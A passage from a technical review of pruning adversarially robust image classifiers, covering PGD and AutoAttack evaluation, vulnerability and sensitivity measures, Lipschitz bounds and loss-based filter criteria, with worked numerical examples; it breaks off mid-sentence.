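# Pruning criteria that target perturbation-sensitive features in robust networks

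## Adversarial training and pruning in brief

Adversarial pruning aims to make a neural network smaller while keeping its resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Most of the work is on image classifiers. The approach combines two older techniques, adversarial training and pruning. Adversarial training makes networks resistant by training them on altered inputs, and it works best when the network is large. Pruning shrinks a network by deleting single weights or whole neurons, channels or filters.

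Ordinary pruning deletes the smallest weights. A few methods, most of them from 2020 to 2022, instead prune units according to how strongly they react to small changes in the input. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, argued that some units amplify a perturbation (the small change that an attacker makes to the input) while others barely respond to it, and proposed pruning the units that amplify it. They reported networks that were both smaller and more robust, though the gain in robustness is harder to establish than the reduction in size.

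### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Take a classifier $g$ that gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one, and an image $x$ that it correctly assigns to class $c$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for $x$ as any valid image $z$ with

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, z) \le \epsilon .$$

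The distance $d$ is usually the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small colour photographs, the usual bound $\epsilon$ is 8/255. Each colour value in these images is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. The usual bound differs between datasets, for example 0.3 of the range on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 4/255 on the much larger ImageNet, so a robustness figure can't be interpreted without its bound.

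The standard defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, W(\theta, x, y), \qquad \text{where} \quad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse), $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes, $W$ for the highest loss that any of those changes can cause on the image, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

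Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

The attack starts at a random point inside the allowed region. On each iteration, it computes which direction of change in each pixel value raises the loss, moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, and clips any value that has left the region back into it ($\Pi$ is this clipping). The training procedure then updates the weights using the gradient at the attacked image. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. Neural networks are not smooth, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

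For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven attack steps of size 2 and a perturbation bound of 8, on the 0–255 scale. The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered ("clean") test images, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under PGD-20, the 20-step version. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so the gain in robustness came with lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training is also slower, because every training step includes a full attack. Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

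### Why PGD alone gives figures that are too high

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation bound. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples, measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a weaker attack overestimates it more.

Croce and Hein traced two of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. With any fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations, so running the attack longer doesn't guarantee a better test. When the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. A defender can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the output scores by a large constant, which changes none of the network's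 decisions. PGD failed against one published CIFAR-10 defence because the gradient was zero for almost every pixel, but the same attack worked once the scores were divided by a constant.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which shrinks its own step size as progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.
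- Auto-PGD on a second loss that does not change when someone rescales the scores.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs only the output scores and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published deterministic models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 of them. Robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and from 66.9% to 26.93% for one later defence. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack, but it has become the usual way to compare defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences by the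 time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

Pruning papers were slow to adopt AutoAttack. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that only nine had used it. They then pruned networks themselves with the published code, tested them with AutoAttack, and compared the results with the PGD figures in the original papers. On CIFAR-10 the original figures were higher by roughly 1.7 to 6.4 points. Some of this gap may come from re-running the methods, because results vary between runs. In some comparisons the re-run network was also larger, but that should have helped it. The choice of attack can therefore introduce an error larger than a claimed gain of two or three points measured with PGD-20 alone.

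### Pruning as the choice of a mask

Let $\theta$ be the $p$ weights of a trained network and let the mask $m$ be a list of $p$ zeros and ones. Multiplying the two entry by entry, written $\theta \odot m$, switches off every weight whose mask entry is zero. Pruning to $k$ remaining weights then means finding

$$m^* \in \arg\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\; \|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta \odot m, x_i, y_i),$$

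where $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask. For a robust network, Piras and colleagues replace the loss on each image by the worst loss within the allowed perturbation, exactly as in adversarial training. The pruning rate is $p/k$, so 4× leaves a quarter of the weights. Many papers quote sparsity, the share removed: 90% sparsity is a rate of 10×, and 99% is 100×.

The formula is infeasible to solve directly. A network with a million weights has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible masks, and gradient descent cannot optimize a mask directly because its entries must be either zero or one. Every practical method therefore uses a rule, called the pruning criterion, to decide what to remove. The oldest criterion still in wide use is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero on the assumption that they matter least. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) call it the gold standard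 of the field but argue against using it on robust networks.

Magnitude pruning normally has three steps. The practitioner trains the dense (unpruned) network, computes and applies the mask, and then fine-tunes, which means training the surviving weights further to make up for the missing ones. For a robust network, the first and last steps normally use adversarial training. Pruning and fine-tuning can be repeated, with some of the weights removed each time, but the comparisons that Piras and colleagues collected show negligible differences between this and pruning once. Of their 26 methods, 15 prune after training. The others build the mask during training, or search for a small subnetwork first and train it afterwards.

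The type of component a mask removes matters as much as the number of entries in the mask. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. The weight matrices keep their shape but contain many zeros, so ordinary hardware gains little speed. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as filters. Removing a filter leaves the matching channel in the next layer without input, so that channel is removed too, leaving a smaller dense network that runs faster on any machine.

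Removing whole filters or units gives a pruning method less flexibility than removing single weights. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that on CIFAR-10, removing single weights kept the most clean and robust accuracy and removing filters kept the least. When Piras and colleagues re-ran that method on a ResNet-18, a common image network, at 10×, it kept 43.68% accuracy under AutoAttack with single weights removed and 37.30% with filters removed. However, one of the four methods they tested in both forms on CIFAR-10 did slightly better with filters. Of the two main methods that act on sensitivity, Madaan and colleagues' removes whole units and Jian and colleagues' removes single weights, so equal pruning rates in their papers do not mean equal difficulty or equal savings.

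### Why robust networks are hard to prune

Adversarial training needs far more network capacity than ordinary training. A robust classifier must give the same label to every image within the bound around a training image, so its decision boundary has to separate boxes rather than points, which makes the boundary more contorted. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that learned well on clean images assigned every image to a single class under adversarial training.

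Ye and colleagues reproduced this on MNIST. Their smallest network reached 98.25% clean accuracy with ordinary training but 11.35% with adversarial training, the same as labeling every test image "1". They tried seven ways of setting the initial weights, with ten random seeds each, and found only two exceptions, both much less accurate than a pruned network of the same size. When they instead adversarially trained a network four times as wide and pruned it to the smallest size during training, it reached 96.22% clean and 89.41% robust accuracy. The small network could therefore represent a robust solution, but training it from scratch did not find one.

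The contrast is milder on CIFAR-10. The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD for the ResNet that Ye and colleagues used, at different widths (width 16 is the standard ResNet-18).

| Width | Adversarially trained at this width | Pruned from width 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.17 / 37.99 |
| 2 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 71.80 / 42.86 |
| 4 | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.85 / 47.19 |
| 8 | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 |
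| 16 | 82.71 / 49.31 | – |

At every width, the pruned network has robust accuracy 0.4 to 3.6 points higher than the network trained from scratch, but no pruned network reaches the 49.31% of the dense network it came from. Ye and colleagues used test images to choose which training checkpoint to report, which probably raises all these numbers a little. Whether pruning improves robustness can therefore depend on whether the baseline is a small network trained from scratch or the original dense network.

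Adversarial training also leaves fewer obvious candidates for magnitude pruning. Ye and colleagues found fewer weights at or near zero after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The loss of robust accuracy becomes clear at high pruning rates. Sehwag and colleagues tested VGG-16, another standard image network, on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack, where the unpruned network had 51.9% robust accuracy. After magnitude pruning and adversarial fine-tuning, it had 47.7% at 10× pruning and 34.1% at 100×. Their own criterion, which gives each weight an importance score and adjusts the scores to lower the loss on adversarial examples, reached 49.5% and 41.7%.

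Those figures depend on having adversarial examples throughout. *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that compressing with an ordinary training objective did not preserve robustness, but adversarial fine-tuning did. Jian and colleagues found that pruning on clean images alone can eliminate robustness against AutoAttack. A review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), likewise distinguishes naive compression, which may lower robustness, from compression that takes robustness into account.

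### Pruning criterion and training penalty

A pruning criterion determines which weights or units are removed. A training penalty is a term added to the loss that changes the weights' values but does not itself remove any. The two are easy to confuse because they are often used together. For example, one method in the survey by Piras and colleagues adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights during adversarial training, then removes the smallest weights. The penalty pushes many weights towards zero, but the pruning criterion is still weight magnitude.

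The two main sensitivity-based methods both use a penalty but choose what to prune differently. Madaan and colleagues prune with a mask over whole units, which they learn by lowering the loss on adversarial examples. When they update the weights, they also penalize how far each unit's output moves between a clean image and its adversarial version. Jian and colleagues penalize the statistical dependence of each layer's output on the input, then keep the largest weights in each layer. Sensitivity affects pruning in their method only by changing the size of the weights, so Piras and colleagues class it as magnitude-based.

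If a network with both a learned mask and a penalty is more robust than an adversarially trained one, the penalty alone might explain the gain, and it could have produced the same gain in a dense network. Only experiments that test the mask and the penalty separately can show how much each contributes.

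## How the perturbation sensitivity of a feature is measured

Madaan and colleagues base both their case for pruning and their training penalty on the vulnerability of a feature. A feature is the value, or the map of values, that a unit outputs for a given image. To measure its vulnerability, they attack the network to turn a clean image into an adversarial one, pass both images through the network, and record how much the feature differs between them. Vulnerability is the average size of this difference over many images.

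### Vulnerability of a unit, a layer and a network

For unit $k$ in layer $l$, the formula is

$$v(z_{lk}, \tilde z_{lk}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,|z_{lk} - \tilde z_{lk}|,$$

where $z_{lk}$ is the unit's output on the clean image and $\tilde z_{lk}$ its output on the adversarial version. The absolute value stops a rise on one image from cancelling a fall on another. Averaging over the $N_l$ units of a layer gives the layer's vulnerability, and averaging over the hidden layers gives the network's:

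$$\bar v_l = \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{k=1}^{N_l} v(z_{lk}, \tilde z_{lk}), \qquad V = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-2} \bar v_l .$$

$L$ is the number of layers, and the average leaves out the final class scores. Madaan and colleagues also add $V$ to the training loss.

The table shows an invented example with a layer of four units and two images. Each cell gives a unit's output on the clean image, then on the adversarial one.

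| Unit | Image 1 | Image 2 | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 → 1.1 | 2.0 → 2.1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| D | 4.0 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 4.8 | 0.20 |

The layer's vulnerability is (0.10 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.15. A criterion that removed the most vulnerable units first would delete B and then D, and would keep C even though it outputs nothing. Vulnerability alone doesn't distinguish a stable unit from a dead one. Madaan and colleagues also use the loss on adversarial examples to set their mask, so the mask does not depend on this ranking alone.

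The measurement needs labelled images, access to the network's gradients, and an attack. *ANP VS*, the code Madaan, Shin and Hwang published with their paper, uses 40 PGD steps for testing, with a bound of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 (slightly under the usual 8/255). Each image needs 40 forward and backward passes to build the adversarial version, plus a forward pass on both the clean and adversarial versions to read the features. Measuring during adversarial training adds much less computation, because the adversarial images already exist and only the clean pass is new.

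### Neuron Sensitivity

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, proposed almost the same measure. They treat each channel of a feature map as one neuron. Suppose the channel's map has $D$ positions and there are $N$ pairs of clean and adversarial images. Write $a_{ij}$ for the channel's value at position $j$ on clean image $i$, and $\tilde a_{ij}$ for its value there on the adversarial version. The neuron's sensitivity is then

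$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N D}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{D} |a_{ij} - \tilde a_{ij}| .$$

The inner sum adds up the absolute changes across the map, and dividing by $D$ averages them so that channels with larger maps don't score higher just because they have more positions. For a channel that outputs an 8×8 map, the average is over 64 positions. For a unit that outputs a single number, the formula is the same as the vulnerability formula. Both measures use the same data and computation.

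Zhang and colleagues used the sensitivity score to choose units to stabilise with a training penalty, and did not prune them. To check whether the score picks out units that matter to an attack, they compared each unit's sensitivity with its contribution to the score of the wrong class the attack targeted, using the second-to-last layer of an ordinarily trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation averaged 0.43 across the ten classes, ranging from 0.36 to 0.53. Some of this moderate correlation could come from units with large outputs, which tend to rank high on both measures.

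Outputs in some layers are much larger than in others, so Zhang and colleagues also define a Sensitivity Ratio, which divides each change by the size of the clean output:

$$\sigma_{\text{Ratio}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_{j} |a_{ij} - \tilde a_{ij}|}{\sum_{j} |a_{ij}|}.$$

Dividing by output size can reverse a ranking. In the four-unit example, D is twice as vulnerable as A, but its ratio is lower (0.045 against 0.075) because its outputs are larger to begin with. C has no ratio because the formula divides zero by zero.

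Small denominators also inflate the ratio in real networks. In the ordinarily trained VGG-16, under PGD with a bound of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the average ratio was 1.54 after the twelfth convolution and 20.59 after the ReLU that follows it. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, can never widen the gap between two numbers. The increase must therefore come from the denominator, which shrinks because ReLU zeroes most of a clean map. Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that ReLU layers amplify the error, but a very high ratio may only mean that a unit is nearly inactive on clean images.

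### Lipschitz bounds

Both measures average over particular images and a particular attack. A Lipschitz constant instead limits the change for every possible input. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $K$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le K\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length. The constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change.

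*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks. The usual substitute is an upper bound. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, sets out, each linear or convolutional layer can stretch a change by at most its spectral norm $\sigma(W)$, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. ReLU stretches nothing, so the product of the spectral norms bounds the whole network. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, apply this to a single channel, with $w_k^{(l)}$ for its own incoming weights:

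$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\|_2 \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)}).$$

Suppose a unit in the second layer has incoming weights 3 and 4, and the first layer has spectral norm 2. The weight vector has length 5, so the unit's output can change by at most 5 × 2 = 10 times the change in the image. An attacker who can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 can move the image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, so the unit's output changes by at most 17.4.

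The calculation needs no images, labels or attack, but the bound is loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation by its maximum amount at once. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* gave two upper bounds, the second up to eight times tighter than the first, and both remained extremely large for image networks such as AlexNet. In 2018, nobody knew whether the true constants were close to these bounds. A finite sample of inputs gives a lower bound, but *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) cautions that a lower bound alone is not enough to support claims about the constant. Vulnerability has the same limit, because the average change under one attack can't exceed the worst possible change and may be far below it.

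Zheng and colleagues compared the bound with measured changes for a different threat, the backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that a specific trigger pattern in the image sets off. In a ResNet-18 with a backdoor, they measured how much each channel's output changed on average when they added the trigger, and found a strong correlation with the bound within each layer. Channels in the same layer share the product over earlier layers, so their bounds differ only in the size of each channel's own weights. Zheng and colleagues remove the channels with unusually large weights, which is close to the reverse of magnitude pruning. For convolutions, they approximate the spectral norm from a reshaped kernel, so the result is an estimate, not a strict bound.

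Lipschitz constants can also guarantee a prediction, which vulnerability can't. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, use a local version, $K_j$, which limits how fast the gap between the predicted class $c$ and another class $j$ can change within a distance $r$ of the image $x$. The prediction stays the same for any perturbation no larger than

$$\gamma = \min\left\{\min_{j \ne c}\frac{g_c(x) - g_j(x)}{K_j},\; r\right\}.$$

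If the predicted class scores 2 points above every other class and each gap can change by at most 4 points per unit of input distance, no input change smaller than 0.5 can alter the prediction, provided $r$ is at least 0.5. Vulnerability does not account for this lead, so a feature movement that changes the prediction on one image may leave it unchanged on another.

### Rescaling a unit changes its vulnerability

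Multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The unit's output grows tenfold, the next layer shrinks it back, and the network computes exactly the same function. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, state this for a unit with incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weight $v$. For any $\lambda > 0$,

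$$\tfrac{v}{\lambda}\max(0, \langle \lambda u, x\rangle) = v\max(0, \langle u, x\rangle).$$

The unit's vulnerability still rises tenfold. Rescaling unit B in the example this way raises its score from 0.30 to 3.0 and the layer average from 0.15 to 0.825, without changing any prediction. Neuron Sensitivity and the channel's Lipschitz bound also rise tenfold. The Sensitivity Ratio stays the same because its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor.

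The opposite change matters more when $V$ is used as a training penalty. In a ReLU network without normalisation, dividing the first layer's weights by 10, multiplying the last layer's by 10 and scaling the biases to match makes every hidden feature ten times smaller. This reduces $V$ by 90% without changing robust accuracy. A penalty on weight size would discourage this rescaling by penalising the large last-layer weights, but $V$ alone does not prevent it.

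Comparing the vulnerability of two separately trained networks is therefore risky. On MNIST, Madaan and colleagues report a vulnerability of 0.045 for an adversarially trained network and 0.412 for one that started from pretrained weights, although their robust accuracies were nearly equal, at 88.03% and 88.26%. A difference in scale could explain the ninefold gap, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

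Batch normalisation, a layer type that ResNets use, removes part of the problem. It subtracts each channel's mean, divides by the channel's standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. If the convolution weights before it grow tenfold, so does the standard deviation, and the normalised output stays the same once the stored statistics are up to date. A score taken before normalisation therefore rises tenfold, while one taken after it doesn't change. But multiplying the learned scale and shift by 10 and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by 10 still raises the score after normalisation tenfold without changing the network's output. Zheng and colleagues merge the convolution and the normalisation into one linear layer before computing their bound, so the bound includes the learned scale.

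Magnitude pruning has the same weakness. When Gonon and colleagues randomly rescaled the units of a trained ResNet-18, magnitude pruning produced a different mask and test accuracy dropped sharply. Their alternative multiplies the absolute weights along each path through the network, then scores a weight by summing the products for all the paths that use it. Rescaling leaves those products unchanged. Without rescaling, the two criteria gave the same clean accuracy on ImageNet when they removed between 10% and 80% of the weights. The path score does not measure sensitivity to input perturbations, but a similar correction would work for vulnerability, because multiplying vulnerability by the size of the unit's outgoing weights would cancel the factor of 10.

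### Removed units lower the average

Madaan and colleagues count removed units as having zero vulnerability, and they argue that sparsity reduces a network's vulnerability for this reason. For example, if two of four units with a vulnerability of 0.1 each are removed at random, the layer average falls from 0.1 to 0.05, although neither remaining unit has become more stable.

The lower figure has some meaning, since removing a unit stops its distortion from reaching the next layer. But removal also discards the unit's useful signal, and the average doesn't measure that loss. Averaging over only the surviving units doesn't fully solve the problem. In the earlier example, deleting unit B lowers the survivors' average from 0.15 to 0.10, though again no survivor has improved. Testing whether training made units more stable requires comparing the same units before and after training.

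The results that Madaan and colleagues published for VGG-16 show how far the average can drift from robustness:

| Network | Vulnerability, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Vulnerability, CIFAR-100 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.077 | 13.79% | 0.143 | 2.81% |
| Bayesian pruning, no adversarial training | 0.037 | 14.30% | 0.067 | 3.12% |
| Adversarial training, no pruning | 0.050 | 49.85% | 0.079 | 19.07% |

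Bayesian pruning halved vulnerability but barely changed robust accuracy. On both datasets, the pruned network had lower vulnerability than the adversarially trained one but less than a third of its robust accuracy. These figures don't separate the effect of the zeroed units from any change in the surviving ones. Either way, low vulnerability does not by itself make a network robust, so it may not fully explain the higher robust accuracy that Madaan and colleagues report for their full method.

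Lipschitz bounds have a similar problem. Feng and colleagues cite a theorem that removing weights at random lowers an upper bound on the expected local Lipschitz constant, yet robustness drops sharply at high sparsity. They attribute this to ill-conditioned weight matrices, which stretch some directions far more than others. Their derivation treats the network as a single linear map, so it is suggestive at best. A simpler explanation, based on the formula for $\gamma$, is that pruning can shrink the lead of the correct class at least as fast as it shrinks the Lipschitz constant.

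### The score depends on the attack

A feature's vulnerability is defined only for a given attack and perturbation bound. Zhang and colleagues measured the Sensitivity Ratio of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at several bounds. At the tenth convolution, the ordinarily trained network had a ratio of 0.47 with a bound of 1 and 1.18 with a bound of 8, while the adversarially trained network had ratios of 0.06 and 0.42. The ordinarily trained network was therefore about eight times as sensitive as the other at the smaller bound, but less than three times as sensitive at the larger one.

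The measured sensitivity also depends on the type of perturbation. The ordinary network's ratio rose layer by layer under PGD, but under random Gaussian noise it peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then rose again.

For pruning, the ranking of units matters more than their absolute scores, and the ranking also changes with the attack. Zhang and colleagues directed attacks at ten target classes and listed the most sensitive units for each. The lists were similar in the lower layers but varied a lot in the upper ones. An upper-layer unit may look sensitive under one attack and stable under another, so a mask based on a single attack could remove the wrong units.

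The measured vulnerability also depends on which network the adversarial examples are made against. Madaan and colleagues compared examples made against the network itself with examples made against a separate adversarially trained network. Vulnerability was lower with the separate network's examples in all 24 comparisons. It dropped from 0.077 to 0.065 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and from 0.364 to 0.199 for one Bayesian network on MNIST.

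A weak attack can also make features look more stable than they are. On CIFAR-10, Madaan and colleagues' ordinary VGG-16 kept 13.79% robust accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues' kept 0.1% under a ten-step PGD attack with a similar bound. The networks differ, but the gap suggests that the first attack was weaker, in which case Madaan and colleagues' vulnerability figures may be too low. Even a strong PGD attack may not find the worst case for an individual unit, because it looks for a perturbation that raises the network's loss, and another within the same bound might change that unit's output more.

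## Whether to remove sensitive units or keep them

Papers on pruning robust networks use "sensitive" in two senses that lead to opposite actions. In one sense, a unit is sensitive if its output changes a lot when an attacker alters the image. Methods that use this sense remove such units because they pass the perturbation on to later layers. In the other sense, a weight or filter is sensitive if altering or deleting it greatly changes the loss on adversarial examples. Methods that use this sense keep it because the network depends on it. A unit that carries most of the evidence for a class and also changes a lot under attack is sensitive in both senses, so the first kind of method would remove it and the second would keep it.

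### Removing the units that move most

Madaan and colleagues aim to remove units with high vulnerability through a learned mask. Vulnerability filter pruning, a 2023 method, applies the idea more directly. It scores each filter by how far an attack distorts the filter's output and removes the filters with the highest scores. It prunes during adversarial training, so the remaining filters can adapt as others are removed. The combined method, DD-VFP, adds a training penalty called the distortion-diminishing loss, which lowers the same distortion during training.

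Its developers report that it gives stronger robustness than earlier defences on several benchmarks and removes more parameters, though clean accuracy falls slightly after pruning. As with Madaan and colleagues' method, the penalty alone could account for the gain.

An invented example shows why the choice could even hurt. Suppose a layer has three units, P, Q and R, and the network must tell two classes apart. A unit's separation is the difference between its average outputs on the two classes, and its distortion is how far an attack can move its output. An attacker can push the output down on images of one class and up on images of the other, and so shrink the separation by twice the distortion.

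| Unit | Separation | Distortion | Separation minus twice the distortion | Layer's gap if this unit goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| R | 0 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column assumes that the next layer adds the three outputs and that the attacker can fully distort all of them at once. Before pruning, the gap is 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0, so attacked images of the two classes just meet. Ranking by distortion removes P, the only unit that separates the classes well, so the classes overlap under attack. Ranking by separation minus twice the distortion removes Q and opens a gap of 0.3. Removing R as well widens it to 0.4.

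Distortion measures the damage a unit passes on but not the signal it contributes. The DD-VFP ranking does not correct for this beyond what the training provides.

Two other papers also consider how useful a feature is. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that using only the robust part of a feature can discard useful cues in the rest, and adjusts the non-robust part to recover them. In *Toward Compact and Robust Model Learning Under Dynamically Perturbed Environments*, Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) compare how much each channel contributes to the final prediction on a clean image and on a noisy one. They keep channels whose two contributions match, so a distortion that later layers ignore does not count against a channel. Because two contributions could also match when both are near zero, as they would be for R, their training loss also makes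 the contribution scores sparse. Their noisy images combine several types of attack with the output of a noise generator, because they want pruned networks that also cope with fog, blur and sensor noise.

### Keeping what the adversarial loss depends on

A score based on the loss covers both signal and distortion, because the loss on adversarial examples rises when the network loses either kind of protection. Zhuang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Network Pruning By Filter Robustness Estimation*, score each filter by its estimated contribution to the adversarial training loss. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive robust optimization method based on structured pruning and adversarial training*, give the formula for a filter with weights $w$:

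$$\text{FRE}(w) = \frac{1}{\|w\|_0}\,\big\|\, w \odot \nabla_w L_{\text{adv}} \,\big\|_2^2 .$$

The gradient $\nabla_w L_{\text{adv}}$ gives the rate at which the adversarial loss changes with each weight. Setting a weight to zero changes it by its full value, so the weight times its gradient estimates how much the loss would change. A filter's score is the sum of the squares of these products, divided by the number of non-zero weights. The method prunes the filters with the lowest scores first.

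A filter with weights 2 and −1 and gradients 0.1 and 0.3 has weight-gradient products of 0.2 and −0.3, so its score is (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065. Deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.1. If both gradients had the opposite sign, deleting it would lower the loss by about 0.1, but the score would still be 0.065. Because the products are squared, the score doesn't show whether deleting a filter would raise or lower the loss.

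In the three-unit example, let the loss be the gap with its sign reversed. Removing P raises the loss by 0.4, removing Q lowers it by 0.3 and removing R lowers it by 0.1. The squares are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, so pruning by a score of this kind removes R first and keeps Q, the most harmful unit. Removing R is still better than removing P, and adversarial training should already have weakened most units like Q, which limits the problem in practice. One clear advantage over vulnerability is that rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the score, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weights grow.

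The procedure starts from an adversarially trained network and continues adversarial training. Every few epochs (passes through the training images), it ranks the filters and switches off the lowest-ranked, raising the share removed until that share reaches the target. Zhuang and colleagues report robust accuracy 12.19 to 37.01 points above earlier methods for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 90% pruned.

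A 37-point lead depends as much on the competing method as on the method being tested. Cao and colleagues compared the same criterion with three others, each at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Network | Unpruned | Filter Robustness Estimation | Smallest filters | HYDRA | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.80 / 44.19 | 74.72 / 41.19 | 42.03 / 22.94 | 12.56 / 3.80 | 13.20 / 9.28 |
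| ResNet-18 | 80.34 / 49.50 | 69.22 / 37.24 | 41.02 / 23.78 | 50.87 / 26.85 | 15.66 / 8.09 |
| MobileNetV1 | 75.07 / 40.94 | 64.48 / 29.56 | 31.15 / 16.73 | 57.81 / 26.35 | 42.79 / 21.05 |

The geometric median criterion removes the filters that others in the layer could best replace. On VGG-16, both this criterion and HYDRA leave the network with clean accuracy close to 10%, which is what random guessing among ten classes would give. HYDRA kept far more robustness when Sehwag and colleagues used it to remove single weights, so its low accuracy on VGG-16 probably comes from applying it to whole filters.

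On the ResNet-18, Filter Robustness Estimation kept 37.24% under PGD. When Piras and colleagues re-ran Ye and colleagues' improved form of magnitude pruning on that architecture, with filters removed at 10×, it did at least as well under AutoAttack, which is stricter. The training set-ups differ, so this doesn't establish that magnitude pruning is as good, but weak baselines account for much of the large leads in the table.

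Cao and colleagues then kept the score and changed only how often the procedure updates the weights relative to the mask. Robust accuracy on the ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity rose from 37.24% to 52.76%, which is above the unpruned network's 49.50%. The increase is also larger than the 10.4-point gap between Filter Robustness Estimation and HYDRA. An automatic version of the schedule reached 62.36% at 70% sparsity. However, Cao and colleagues write that they generate adversarial examples from clean test images and carry out the adversarial training accordingly. If they trained on those images, the robust accuracies are too high. A Qian Wang of Wuhan University is an author of both papers, so the later results aren't a fully independent check.

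### Masking Adversarial Damage

Lee, Kim and Ro (2022), in *Masking Adversarial Damage*, also keep what matters to the adversarial loss, but they score single weights and use second derivatives. Their starting point is a classic criterion from 1990, Optimal Brain Damage. When the weights change by $\Delta w$, the loss changes by approximately

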